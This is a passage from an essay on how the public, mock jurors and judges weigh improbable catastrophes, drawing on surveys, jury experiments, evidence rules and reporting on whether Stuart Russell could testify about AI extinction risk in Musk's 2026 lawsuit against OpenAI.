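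The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent or a second intelligent species came next. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear humans misusing AI than AI acting alone. AI Impacts calls its polls "small and scrappy", and they can't establish which arguments work. But they show that a third of people may change their answer within a few minutes, often for reasons that don't obviously support the change.

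### An evening at Harvard

A survey of a live audience gave more orderly results. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after, and could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 who attended.

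*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimated chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, but this overstates the change because attendees chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Most attendees (54 of 89) chose the same range both times.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
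|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the decline in that group may not be meaningful. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and attendees impressed by the talk might have underrated how much they knew beforehand.

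The attendees were not typical members of the public. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered a student survey in 2024. The probability question also asked attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Only one of its seven answer ranges lay below 5%, so someone who accepted the AI experts' 3% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought the chance was one in a billion.

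The study's larger problem is that it had no control group, so we don't know how many people would have changed their estimates after a talk on some other subject. The AI Impacts polls offer a rough comparison. In those polls, 35% of people changed their answers after a single argument, while 39% did so at Harvard after an hour. But the changes in the AI Impacts polls were split fairly evenly between increases and decreases, whereas at Harvard 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. Accidental changes wouldn't be so lopsided, so something pushed the audience towards higher estimates. It could have been Soares's arguments or the wish to agree with a speaker who had just spent an hour making his case. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it.

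The newcomers' large shift is puzzling because, before the event, people who had heard a lot about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. If hearing the case for AI risk permanently raised people's estimates, the well-read attendees should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The effect may wear off, or further reading may supply objections that cancel it. Newcomers who attend such an event may also be unusually anxious to begin with. A second survey a few months later would have helped to decide between these explanations.

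Both audiences were given counterarguments, but Harvard's became more worried and AI Impacts' readers became less worried. This may be because Soares was there to answer the objections, while nobody answered the ones printed under AI Impacts' arguments. The audiences were so different, though, that this is only a guess.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics of extinction warnings are less concerned with whether the warnings change people's probability estimates than with whether they distract from other problems. They argue that people who are thinking about the end of humanity will stop thinking about biased algorithms and lost jobs. Slovic and colleagues' "finite reservoir of concern" would make this plausible, since worrying about one danger would leave less concern for others.

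In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people were much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

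This is much stronger evidence than the Harvard survey, because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random and had over a hundred times as many participants. But their study tests only part of the objection. People answering a questionnaire can say they are very concerned about everything, while a legislature has to choose which bill to debate and a newspaper has to choose what goes on its front page. Extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if people remain just as concerned about them. The participants also saw only a few headlines on one occasion, rather than months of coverage.

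The finding that present harms worry people more agrees with the German survey in which the public saw more personal risk in AI surveillance than in AI destroying humanity. It also helps explain why the voters who call extinction likely rank it below the cost of living. Their more immediate worries remain even after they hear about extinction.

### What a lay probability can measure

A person who has never thought about the probability of human extinction doesn't have a number ready when a pollster asks. She may have an impression, such as "it could happen, but it probably won't", which she has to turn into an answer. Depending on the response format, she might answer 2%, 1 in 30 million or "1 to 5%". Each answer is sincere, but multiplying it by eight billion lives would produce an expected loss she never had in mind.

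Lay people's probability estimates therefore can't show whether the public overreacts to the risk of AI catastrophe or dismisses it. Either conclusion requires comparing the public's estimate with a better one, and the result depends on how the pollster asked the question. Comparisons between surveys that used different question formats are unreliable for the same reason, and respondents who say they are "concerned" don't necessarily think a catastrophe is likely.

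People's comparisons between dangers may be more stable than their numerical estimates. When the tournament's organisers asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages, the graduates' estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million, but the median for AI remained about half the median for all causes of extinction (40% of it in the percentage format and 50% in the "1 in X" format). In 2023, YouGov found that fewer Americans considered AI a likely cause of extinction than nuclear weapons or world war, and in Rethink Priorities' poll AI ranked below the four other specific threats listed. The tournament's experts and superforecasters, by contrast, gave AI the largest share when they divided money among threats to humanity. Deciding where extra money should go isn't quite the same as ranking dangers by likelihood, and the public's ranking may have changed since 2023. But this evidence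 suggests that if the public misjudged AI relative to other threats, it worried too little about it.

Changes in lay estimates can also be informative if the wording stays fixed and there is a comparison group. Hoes and Gilardi could show that their headlines raised concern about catastrophe, even though nobody knows what level of concern would be correct. An answer that doesn't change is harder to interpret. Three-quarters of the Harvard attendees who knew the arguments well gave the same range before and after. They may have thought the question through, or they may just have already made up their minds.

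An interviewer could learn more by showing a respondent both her answers, 2% and 1 in 30 million, and asking which one she would defend and why. Her reasons would be better evidence of what she believes than either number.

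## How do mock jurors handle small risks and frightening evidence?

Unlike someone answering a poll, a juror hears evidence from both sides, watches lawyers cross-examine the experts and has to explain her view to the rest of the jury. She also has to act on a probability, for example by deciding whether a company should have paid to prevent an accident. Psychologists mostly study such decisions with mock juries, in which research participants decide a simulated case, alone or after deliberating together.

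### A trial with nothing at stake

Real verdicts are hard to learn from because no two cases are alike. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* adds that court archives usually record only a few facts about each case, and that the services that report verdicts favour large awards. In a mock-jury experiment, everyone receives the same case except for one detail, such as whether the file includes a photograph of the body. Researchers assign the versions at random, so any difference in verdicts comes from that detail or from chance.

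This control makes the trial less realistic. Many participants are students, most participants read a short summary or watch a recording, and nobody goes to prison or loses money because of the verdict. Most also decide alone. MacCoun argues in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that such simulations can show that a bias exists but can't measure how large it is in actual trials.

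Juries can add punitive damages to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne gave mock juries four cases in which real courts had ultimately refused such damages, and 58% of the juries awarded them. Feigenson points out in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) that real juries in 74 American counties awarded them in only 4.5% of civil trials between 1988 and 1990. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since many real plaintiffs have no serious claim to punitive damages.

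Feigenson also objects that the courts had refused damages in all four cases, so a mock jury could disagree with them only by punishing too readily. This design can detect jurors overreacting to a risk but not dismissing one, and much of the research on juries and risk has the same slant. ExxonMobil paid for part of that research while contesting a multibillion-dollar punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Feigenson does not hold this funding against the researchers. He accepts most of their findings but thinks they sometimes describe the results in a way that makes juries look worse.

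### One match in a thousand

In research published in 2001, Jonathan Koehler gave two groups of mock jurors the same DNA evidence but described the risk of a coincidental match differently. He gave one group a probability, such as 0.1%, and the other a frequency, such as one in 1,000, worded to draw attention to the other people who would match. Times Higher Education reports that 56% of the first group thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of the second.

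His explanation, exemplar-cueing theory, is related to the availability heuristic. According to *‘The Innocent v The Fickle Few’*, the weight people give to a match statistic depends on how easily its wording lets them think of examples of other people who would match. A 0.1% chance that one suspect matches by accident brings nobody else to mind, while "one in 1,000" in a city of a million people suggests 1,000 others who would match.

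Neither wording is more accurate, and the right conclusion depends on how many other people could have left the DNA. If N people could have, with nothing else to distinguish them, and each innocent person has a probability p of matching, the chance that a matching defendant is the source is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,p}$$

With p at one in 1,000, this gives very different answers:

| People who could have left the DNA | Other matches expected | Chance that the defendant is the source |
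|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A juror who is 99% sure is therefore right if the other evidence has narrowed the suspects to about ten, but badly wrong if the police found the defendant by searching a database of the whole city. Koehler's groups had the same evidence, though, so the wording must have misled at least one of them. Legal training may not help much. *Statistics in the Jury Box* reports that the jurists in such studies, like the students and mock jurors, tended to give DNA statistics a different weight than probability theory prescribes.

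An expert witness on AI could describe the same estimate as "a 3% chance" or as "three of every 100 futures like ours". Exemplar-cueing theory predicts that jurors will give the catastrophe more weight if they hear the second version, because it prompts them to picture those three futures. The effect might be weaker than in Koehler's experiment, though, because his jurors were thinking of real people in a real city.

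### When 1% counts as likely

Many American states can confine a sex offender after his prison sentence ends if he is likely to offend again. Florida's courts take "likely" to mean more likely than not, but Texas gives jurors no definition. Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014), in *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, surveyed 153 real jurors who had just decided 14 Texas cases. All 14 juries had chosen to confine the offender. On the questionnaire, jurors judged whether an offender with a given chance of committing a new sex crime was "likely" to commit one.

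| Chance of a new sex crime | Jurors who called it "likely" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6% |
| 15% | 81.7% |
| 25% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 100% |

About 3.2% of sex offenders released from Texas prisons faced a new sexual charge within roughly five years. More than half of the jurors would therefore have called an average released offender likely to reoffend. If a state confined everyone with a 1% chance of reoffending, 99 of every 100 men it locked up would never reoffend.

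Knighton and colleagues suggest that jurors thought more about how terrible the crime would be than how likely it was, much as Sunstein's account of probability neglect would predict. They also consider two other explanations, that jurors may be poor at handling numbers or that they may have wanted to confine the man and then found a reason.

One pattern in the answers fits that last explanation. Experts had given each jury the man's score on a standard risk scale. Of the jurors who heard a score in the two lowest categories, 74% called a 1% chance likely, compared with 31% of those who heard a high score. A juror who has just voted to confine a low-scoring man needs a low threshold to justify her vote. The 1% question also always came first, so it could have anchored the answers that followed.

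In the four trials where the defence called its own expert, 39% of jurors called a 1% chance likely, compared with 59% of the other jurors. Hearing a second expert may have made jurors more demanding, but experts were not assigned to trials at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways.

The Texas jurors didn't ignore probability, since many who rejected 1% accepted 15% or 25%. But their answers suggest that "likely" can mean "likely enough to act on" when the harm is grave. That might also explain why some poll respondents call human extinction likely. A juror who says an AI catastrophe is likely could have almost any probability in mind.

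### Before and after the flood

Civil courts often have to decide whether someone should have prevented an accident. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A defendant owes a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without the precaution, and L is the loss if the accident happens. P times L is the expected loss. P must be the probability that a reasonable person would have estimated before the accident, but a jury applies the test after it has happened.

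Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can set aside their knowledge of how events turned out. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for a winter operator who would raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

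Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The rest heard the same witnesses as jurors in a trial, where they learned that the city had not hired anyone, a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. Only 24% of the committee members would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one.

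In one version of the trial, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is 20/20 and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made little difference. 56% of jurors who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't. Earlier experiments had reduced hindsight bias by making people write down reasons something else might have happened, so just asking jurors to imagine alternatives may be too weak.

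The students' probability estimates may be poor evidence of what they believed about floods. The two most common answers were 5% and 15%, on either side of the 10% cut-off, so students may have decided whether to blame the city and then picked a number to match. That wouldn't explain why they blamed the city more often after a flood.

A flood is also evidence about the risk of floods. Suppose a juror thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, for an average of 10%. If a flood comes in the first winter, she should now give the higher figure a 75% chance, because a flood is three times as probable if that figure is correct. Her average then rises to 12.5%. Her reasoning is sound, but the law forbids it because the city couldn't have learned from a flood that hadn't happened yet.

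Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that the committee members may have been the ones who erred. People may assume that whatever hasn't happened yet won't happen, which the researchers call a foresight bias. The witnesses' evidence gives only limited support for this in Duluth. The river had risen to dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, and never as high as the new bridge, so a flood risk above 10% a year seems hard to justify. For a danger with no such records, it would be hard to tell which group was closer to the truth.

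### A hundred times the damage

*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) used a more representative sample and a case with higher stakes. Jury-eligible citizens watched a video about a railroad under a federal order to stop running trains on a dangerous section of track. One-third decided whether the order should stand. The rest learned that the trains had kept running and an accident had polluted a river, then decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

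*What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) reports the decisions of 277 citizens in a case about a railroad accident. Of those who judged the case as it stood before the accident, 33% decided against the railroad, compared with 67% of those who judged it afterwards. This hindsight effect was slightly smaller when people were asked to act as jurors rather than give a personal opinion.

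The size of the loss, by contrast, had no effect on anything that Hastie, Schkade and Payne measured. Of the participants who read that the accident had done $240,000 of damage, 66% decided against the railroad, compared with 68% of those who read that it had done $24 million. By Hand's formula, the $2.3 million track repair was worth paying for if a $24 million accident had a probability above 9.6%, but not if the accident would do only $240,000 of damage, even if it was certain to happen.

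But the mock jurors could reasonably have given the same verdict in both versions if they were punishing the railroad for the harm it risked rather than the harm it caused. A train that spills chemicals into a river could easily have done far more than $240,000 of damage, and the railroad couldn't have known that it wouldn't.

### Punishing a company for doing the sums

The economist W. Kip Viscusi kept the expected loss constant in another experiment and varied how it was made up. A cargo door on an airliner had a defect that would cost $2,000 to repair. The airline left it alone, and an accident followed. Feigenson gives the four versions:

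| Chance of an accident | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $15,000 of property | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 million of property | $1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $150 million, with 29 deaths | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.5 billion, with 290 deaths | $1,500 |

The repair always cost more than the expected loss, so the airline wasn't negligent under Hand's formula. Yet 84% of the mock jurors voted for punitive damages, which require something worse than negligence. The share was 74% to 78% when only property was lost and about 95% when people died, although the deaths were far less probable than the property losses.

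Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a claim of AI catastrophe because it pairs a tiny probability with an enormous harm. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi drew a similar conclusion from a series of accident cases he gave to almost 500 citizens. He reports that their errors in applying negligence rules were particularly great when the probability was low and the loss was large.

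Feigenson doubts that the cargo-door verdicts were all errors. The repair cost only $500 more than the expected loss, and a juror may believe that a company should prevent foreseeable deaths unless the cost is far out of proportion to the risk. That juror could accept the airline's figures and still blame it. We also can't tell whether the large death toll made jurors neglect the probability or just made them angrier, because the accident had already happened in every version.

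Jurors can also punish companies for having studied a risk. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the cost of design changes with the likely burn injuries. Viscusi (2000) wondered whether jurors would object to such a calculation even if a company did it properly. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, he gave almost 500 jury-eligible citizens descriptions of a car accident in which the company either had or hadn't weighed safety against cost.

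Mock jurors were no less likely to award punitive damages when a company had done a sound analysis. They made larger awards against companies that used a higher value for each life, as government agencies do. Viscusi thinks the higher figure acted as an anchor and pulled the award upwards.

Viscusi sees this as another case of hindsight distorting judgment. MacCoun replies that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight can't explain why the results differed between versions. Jurors may simply have different values from economists and think worse of a company that knowingly accepted deaths to save money.

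The law partly supports them. The instructions that Hastie and Viscusi used in the railroad case required jurors to find that the defendant was conscious of a grave danger and disregarded it. A risk analysis is good evidence that the company knew of the danger. However, jurors also had to find a gross departure from ordinary care, and a careful analysis is evidence against that.

AI companies could face the same problem. Several of their leaders have warned publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe, and a lawyer could present those warnings as proof that the companies understood the danger and continued anyway. If jurors treat AI companies as Viscusi's participants treated car makers, a company that publishes a careful estimate of the risk might do worse in court than one that never estimated it. This would give companies a reason to stay silent, which would leave everyone less able to judge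 the risk.

### Guacamole on the carpet

Jurors usually decide some time after they hear the evidence, and vividness may matter more by then. In 1980, Robert Reyes, William Thompson and Gordon Bower had people read arguments for and against a man accused of drunk driving. In the plain version of one prosecution argument, he staggered into a table at a party and knocked a bowl to the floor. The vivid version added that the bowl held guacamole, which splattered over a white shag carpet, details that have no bearing on whether he was drunk.

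Vividness had no clear effect on judgments of the defendant's guilt immediately after reading. Two days later, people who had read vivid prosecution arguments were more inclined to think him guilty than those who had read vivid defence arguments, probably because they remembered the vivid details better than the rest. Many experiments measure persuasion immediately and could miss a delayed effect like this. But this is a single result about a minor crime, and later studies of vivid messages have mostly found little effect.

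Photographs of injuries and corpses are a stronger test because they are memorable and also cause disgust and anger. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Rebecca Hofstein Grady and colleagues combined the mock-jury experiments on gruesome photographs. They found that the photographs upset people and, on average, made them slightly more likely to decide against the defendant.

Photographs may not need to be gruesome to sway mock jurors. In a 2006 experiment by David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty, mock jurors who saw photographs, whether gruesome or neutral, convicted more often than those who saw none. Those who saw gruesome photographs were angrier with the defendant, and their anger was linked to giving the prosecution's evidence more weight.

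A photograph of a corpse proves a death that usually nobody disputes, so the prosecution loses little if the jury never sees it. In an argument about human extinction from AI, the frightening part is often what the parties disagree about. A judge could remove a film clip or a graphic description of mass death, but couldn't make the claim itself less frightening without changing it.

Another difference is that the photographs concern a crime someone has committed, and jurors direct their anger at the defendant. A forecast of extinction may frighten people without giving them a culprit to be angry with, and fear and anger can lead to different decisions.

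### Does talking it over help?

Real jurors deliberate, which might correct individual errors. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this in a study published in 2000. According to Feigenson, more than 3,000 jury-eligible adults watched a video of a case and individually decided how harshly to punish the defendant, either on a scale from 0 to 8 or in dollars. They then met in over 500 juries of six to agree on an answer.

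Discussion pushed the ratings towards the extremes, making juries more severe when individual jurors had favoured severe punishment and more lenient when they had favoured leniency. The dollar awards moved only upwards. When a jury awarded anything, its award was above the median of its members' earlier choices 83% of the time, and at least as high as the highest of those choices 27% of the time.

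Averaging accounts for part of this. Suppose six jurors favour $100,000, $200,000, $500,000, $500,000, $1 million and $10 million. The median is $500,000, but the average is about $2 million, so a jury that averaged its members' figures would seem to have become four times harsher. But averaging can't explain awards as high as the highest individual choice. The researchers suggest that when jurors discuss punishing a company, those arguing for a larger penalty have an advantage because the amount has no upper limit.

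Feigenson offers a more charitable explanation. Most members of these juries already favoured punishment, perhaps each for a different reason. A juror who hears five new reasons to punish has grounds to become more severe, and deliberation is meant to change minds in this way. Without a record of the discussions, we can't tell whether the jurors learned something or just followed the majority.

Deliberation also made the awards less predictable. In the five cases with the highest awards, the median jury chose $10 million, but one jury in ten chose $510,000 or less and one in ten chose $29 million or more. In a related experiment, simulated juries agreed closely about how outrageous each defendant's behaviour was (correlations of 0.86 to 0.89) but much less about how much money to award (0.42). Lay people's numerical estimates of extinction risk are similarly unsteady.

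A probability can't exceed 100%, so a jury discussing the risk of AI catastrophe may behave more like the juries that used the bounded punishment scale. If so, discussion could make six people who lean towards taking the risk seriously more worried, and six who think it sounds like a film more dismissive. The same evidence could therefore produce opposite verdicts, depending on who was on the jury.

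MacCoun cites evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, which matters because participants in the Duluth and railroad studies all decided alone.

### Are judges any better?

Judges decide many cases without a jury, and they have more practice than jurors. Hastie and Viscusi gave 95 American state judges the railroad case. Before the accident, 15% decided against the railroad, and after it 25% did, compared with 33% and 67% of the citizens. But the judges' estimates of the chance of a serious accident still nearly doubled in hindsight.

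The judges seem to have been stricter about what the law required. They awarded punitive damages only when their own estimates implied that the benefits of repairing the track would have been more than 3.6 times the cost. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes the researchers' broader case against juries. MacCoun reports that Lempert argues judges and citizens showed roughly comparable hindsight bias once we allow for differences in how the two groups took part.

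Judges were less calm about the cargo door. About 30% of some 90 judges voted for punitive damages, and 69% did so in the version with 290 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance. Viscusi's *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* likewise finds that judges avoided many of the jurors' mistakes but still made systematic errors, particularly about unlikely events with large losses.

In a 2001 study, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges several problems, including one about a barrel that had broken loose at a warehouse and hurt a passer-by. Workers secured one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one had a 1% chance. The judges had to say how likely it was that carelessness had caused the accident.

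If workers secured a million barrels, they would secure 1,000 carelessly, and 900 of those (90%) would break loose. They would secure the other 999,000 properly, and 9,990 of those would break loose. Carelessness would therefore explain 900 of 10,890 accidents, or about 8%. Roughly 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76% to 100%. Many presumably noticed the 90% and overlooked how rare carelessness was.

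The same three researchers found in 2011 that legal rules can keep a judge's mistaken intuition from affecting a ruling. They asked 900 judges whether the police had enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had found evidence thought such a discovery more likely than other judges did, but ruled on its legality in much the same way. The researchers attribute this to the detailed law on searches, which discourages judges from relying on intuition. Judges do not yet have comparable law for assessing the chance of an AI catastrophe.

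Judges may also be wary of uncertain risks. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, asked state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a manufacturer. The old drug had a known 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a patient. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but the true figure could be from zero to 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on the best estimate, 57% of the judges chose the old one. They explained that companies receive less blame for familiar hazards, so some may have been predicting how courts would react rather than stating their own preference. Either way, a new technology with disputed risks would be at a disadvantage.

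### Judging a harm that hasn't happened

Most of these experiments ask people to judge a case after an accident. No trial could follow human extinction, so a court can consider that risk only in advance, for example when asked to stop a company from building an AI system. The people who judged the drawbridge and the railroad before any accident are therefore the better guide, and they weren't easily alarmed. Three-quarters of the Duluth committee declined to pay for a drawbridge operator. Two-thirds of the citizens would have let the railroad keep running trains on track that federal safety officials wanted closed.

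If people treat AI in the same way, they are more likely to err in such a case by dismissing the risk. But the Duluth and railroad participants were judging ordinary accidents with modest losses, and a claim that everyone might die could provoke a stronger reaction even in advance. The Texas jurors were also judging a crime that hadn't happened yet, and they accepted very low probabilities as reason enough to act. However, they were judging a particular man who had done such things before, whereas no AI system has caused human extinction.

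Hindsight would matter more for smaller AI disasters, which experts consider much more likely than extinction. After such a disaster, jurors would probably judge the company responsible more harshly than they would have the day before, and they might see its earlier risk assessments as strong evidence against it.

Mock-jury researchers have begun to study ordinary disputes involving AI. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about treatment. Following the advice didn't generally count against a doctor, so people don't seem to condemn every decision that involves AI. But we can infer little from this about how jurors would react to testimony about extinction, because trusting a machine's advice about one patient is very different from risking a catastrophe.

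Hand's formula also gives strange results when the possible loss is all of humanity. Suppose we value each life at $10 million, roughly as American regulators do. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people then has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, or $80 billion. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected loss is about $300 trillion, more than twice what the world economy produces in a year. A juror who applied the formula literally would have to demand almost any precaution that removed the risk, however expensive.

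A precaution might remove only part of the risk, and the formula should count only that part. If a costly safety measure lowered the chance of extinction from 0.38% to 0.37%, the saving would be 800,000 expected lives, or $8 trillion. If it instead drove development to a less careful company, the saving could be zero or negative. The parties in court would then dispute how much the precaution would change the probability, which is even harder to estimate than the probability itself. The students in the drawbridge experiment, by contrast, knew that an operator would prevent the flood.

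## What have courts done with claims of improbable catastrophe?

Researchers choose what mock jurors hear, but in a real trial a judge first decides what the jury may hear, and sometimes whether the case can go ahead. Claims of catastrophe have come up in three recent American cases about AI and in two older ones, about a particle collider and a nuclear reactor. No court in these cases has ruled on how likely the catastrophe was.

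### What a jury may hear

Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most here. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Which facts matter depends on the legal claim. If an electricity supplier sues an AI company over an unpaid bill, the chance of human extinction is irrelevant, even if it is 50%.

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to lead jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as fear. It isn't unfair just because it damages one side, since all good evidence does that. The same rule covers evidence that would confuse the issues, mislead the jury or waste time. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, a judge who thinks the two are about equal should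 admit the evidence.

Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that her testimony will probably help the jury and probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field accepts it. Four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner*, the Court added that a judge need not admit an opinion if only the expert's own word connects it to the data.

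A numerical forecast of extinction does badly on these tests because nobody can give the error rate of a method for predicting something that has never happened. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such forecasts rest only on the forecaster's judgment, a judge may exclude them under *Joiner*. But an expert doesn't need a number to explain how people might lose control of an AI system, and a judge could reasonably admit that explanation while excluding the percentage.

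### An estimate that might frighten the jury

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission by turning it into a profit-making business. One of his expert witnesses was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the dangers of AI.

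At a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI tried to keep Russell from testifying. Local News Matters reports that the company accepted his credentials but argued that his opinions were only personal views without adequate scientific support. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably let him testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least bar his opinion that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at almost everything, could threaten humanity's existence. Russell had put that risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years.

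The lawyer objected that Russell had no scientific basis for the figure, an argument under Rule 702, and that jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families, an argument under Rule 403. Musk's lawyers didn't estimate the risk themselves, and cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed. The judge said she would look at the question again before ruling.

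At the same hearing, she excluded evidence of Musk's alleged ketamine use, largely because OpenAI had not organised evidence of the drug's effects or connected it to particular decisions. But she allowed testimony that he had been at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, and told his lawyer that going there was no big deal in the Bay Area. How prejudicial a fact is therefore depends partly on what local people already think of it. Many Bay Area jurors had presumably heard that AI might end humanity, so Russell's testimony might have alarmed them less than it would have alarmed jurors elsewhere.

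OpenAI's point about jurors' families still has some merit. American courts generally forbid lawyers to ask jurors to imagine themselves in an injured person's place, because doing so may stop them from judging the case impartially. A witness who predicts human extinction is describing harm to the jurors and their families, so they may imagine themselves as victims without being asked.

### What Musk said and Russell could not

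The trial began in Oakland on 27 April. Musk testified that AI might solve all diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone". He also described the worst case as a "terminator situation". The judge called a break and, after the jurors left, told Musk and his lawyers that the jury had understood the point and heard enough about extinction.

On 30 April, before the jury came in, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Russell should be free to discuss catastrophic risks. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports much of the exchange. Molo called it ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. When he insisted that the risks were real, Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied, "I believe you may believe that." Molo answered that many experts shared this opinion, and said, "We all could die because of AI." The judge responded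 that it was ironic that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite the risks, a reply also reported in TechRadar's *‘This is a real risk, we all could die’*. She ruled that Russell could testify about the risks she had found credible but not about extinction or catastrophe. She said the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, though a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

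Her remarks suggest more than one reason for the ruling. If she ruled as she did because extinction was irrelevant to Musk's claims, the ruling isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. The same is true if she mainly feared the testimony's effect on jurors, since a frightening claim can be true. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* gives this second reason, reporting that she considered the testimony prejudicial and would not allow the word "extinction". Only her comment about risks she had "found credible" suggests that she doubted the forecast itself, and even that might mean only that Russell hadn't supported it well enough for a courtroom. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that a judge examined the case for AI extinction and rejected it.

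The argument from relevance seems mostly right. To decide whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust and then broken it, jurors needed to know what the founders had wanted and promised. A shared fear of AI would help explain why they chose a nonprofit, whether or not the fear was justified. Someone who raises money to protect the Earth from an asteroid can misuse the money even if the asteroid doesn't exist. Musk described his own fears, but Russell wasn't one of the founders, so he could mainly help jurors judge whether those fears were reasonable.

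Molo could answer that jurors who thought the danger absurd might not believe that anyone had sincerely founded a charity to prevent it. Russell's support would then have had some value as evidence. But Russell could have given that support by telling jurors that many serious scientists share the concern, which would probably have frightened them less than a yearly probability of extinction.

Russell, who testified on 4 May, was the only expert Musk called to address AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). He told jurors about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. He called this "winner take all" struggle itself a threat to humanity,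 according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*.

The jurors therefore knew that some people expect AI to threaten humanity, but no expert told them how that might happen or how likely it was. They heard the most vivid version of the claim from a man who was seeking as much as $134 billion. The judge excluded a scientist's testimony on the subject, which OpenAI's lawyers could have tested by cross-examination.

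### A verdict about a deadline

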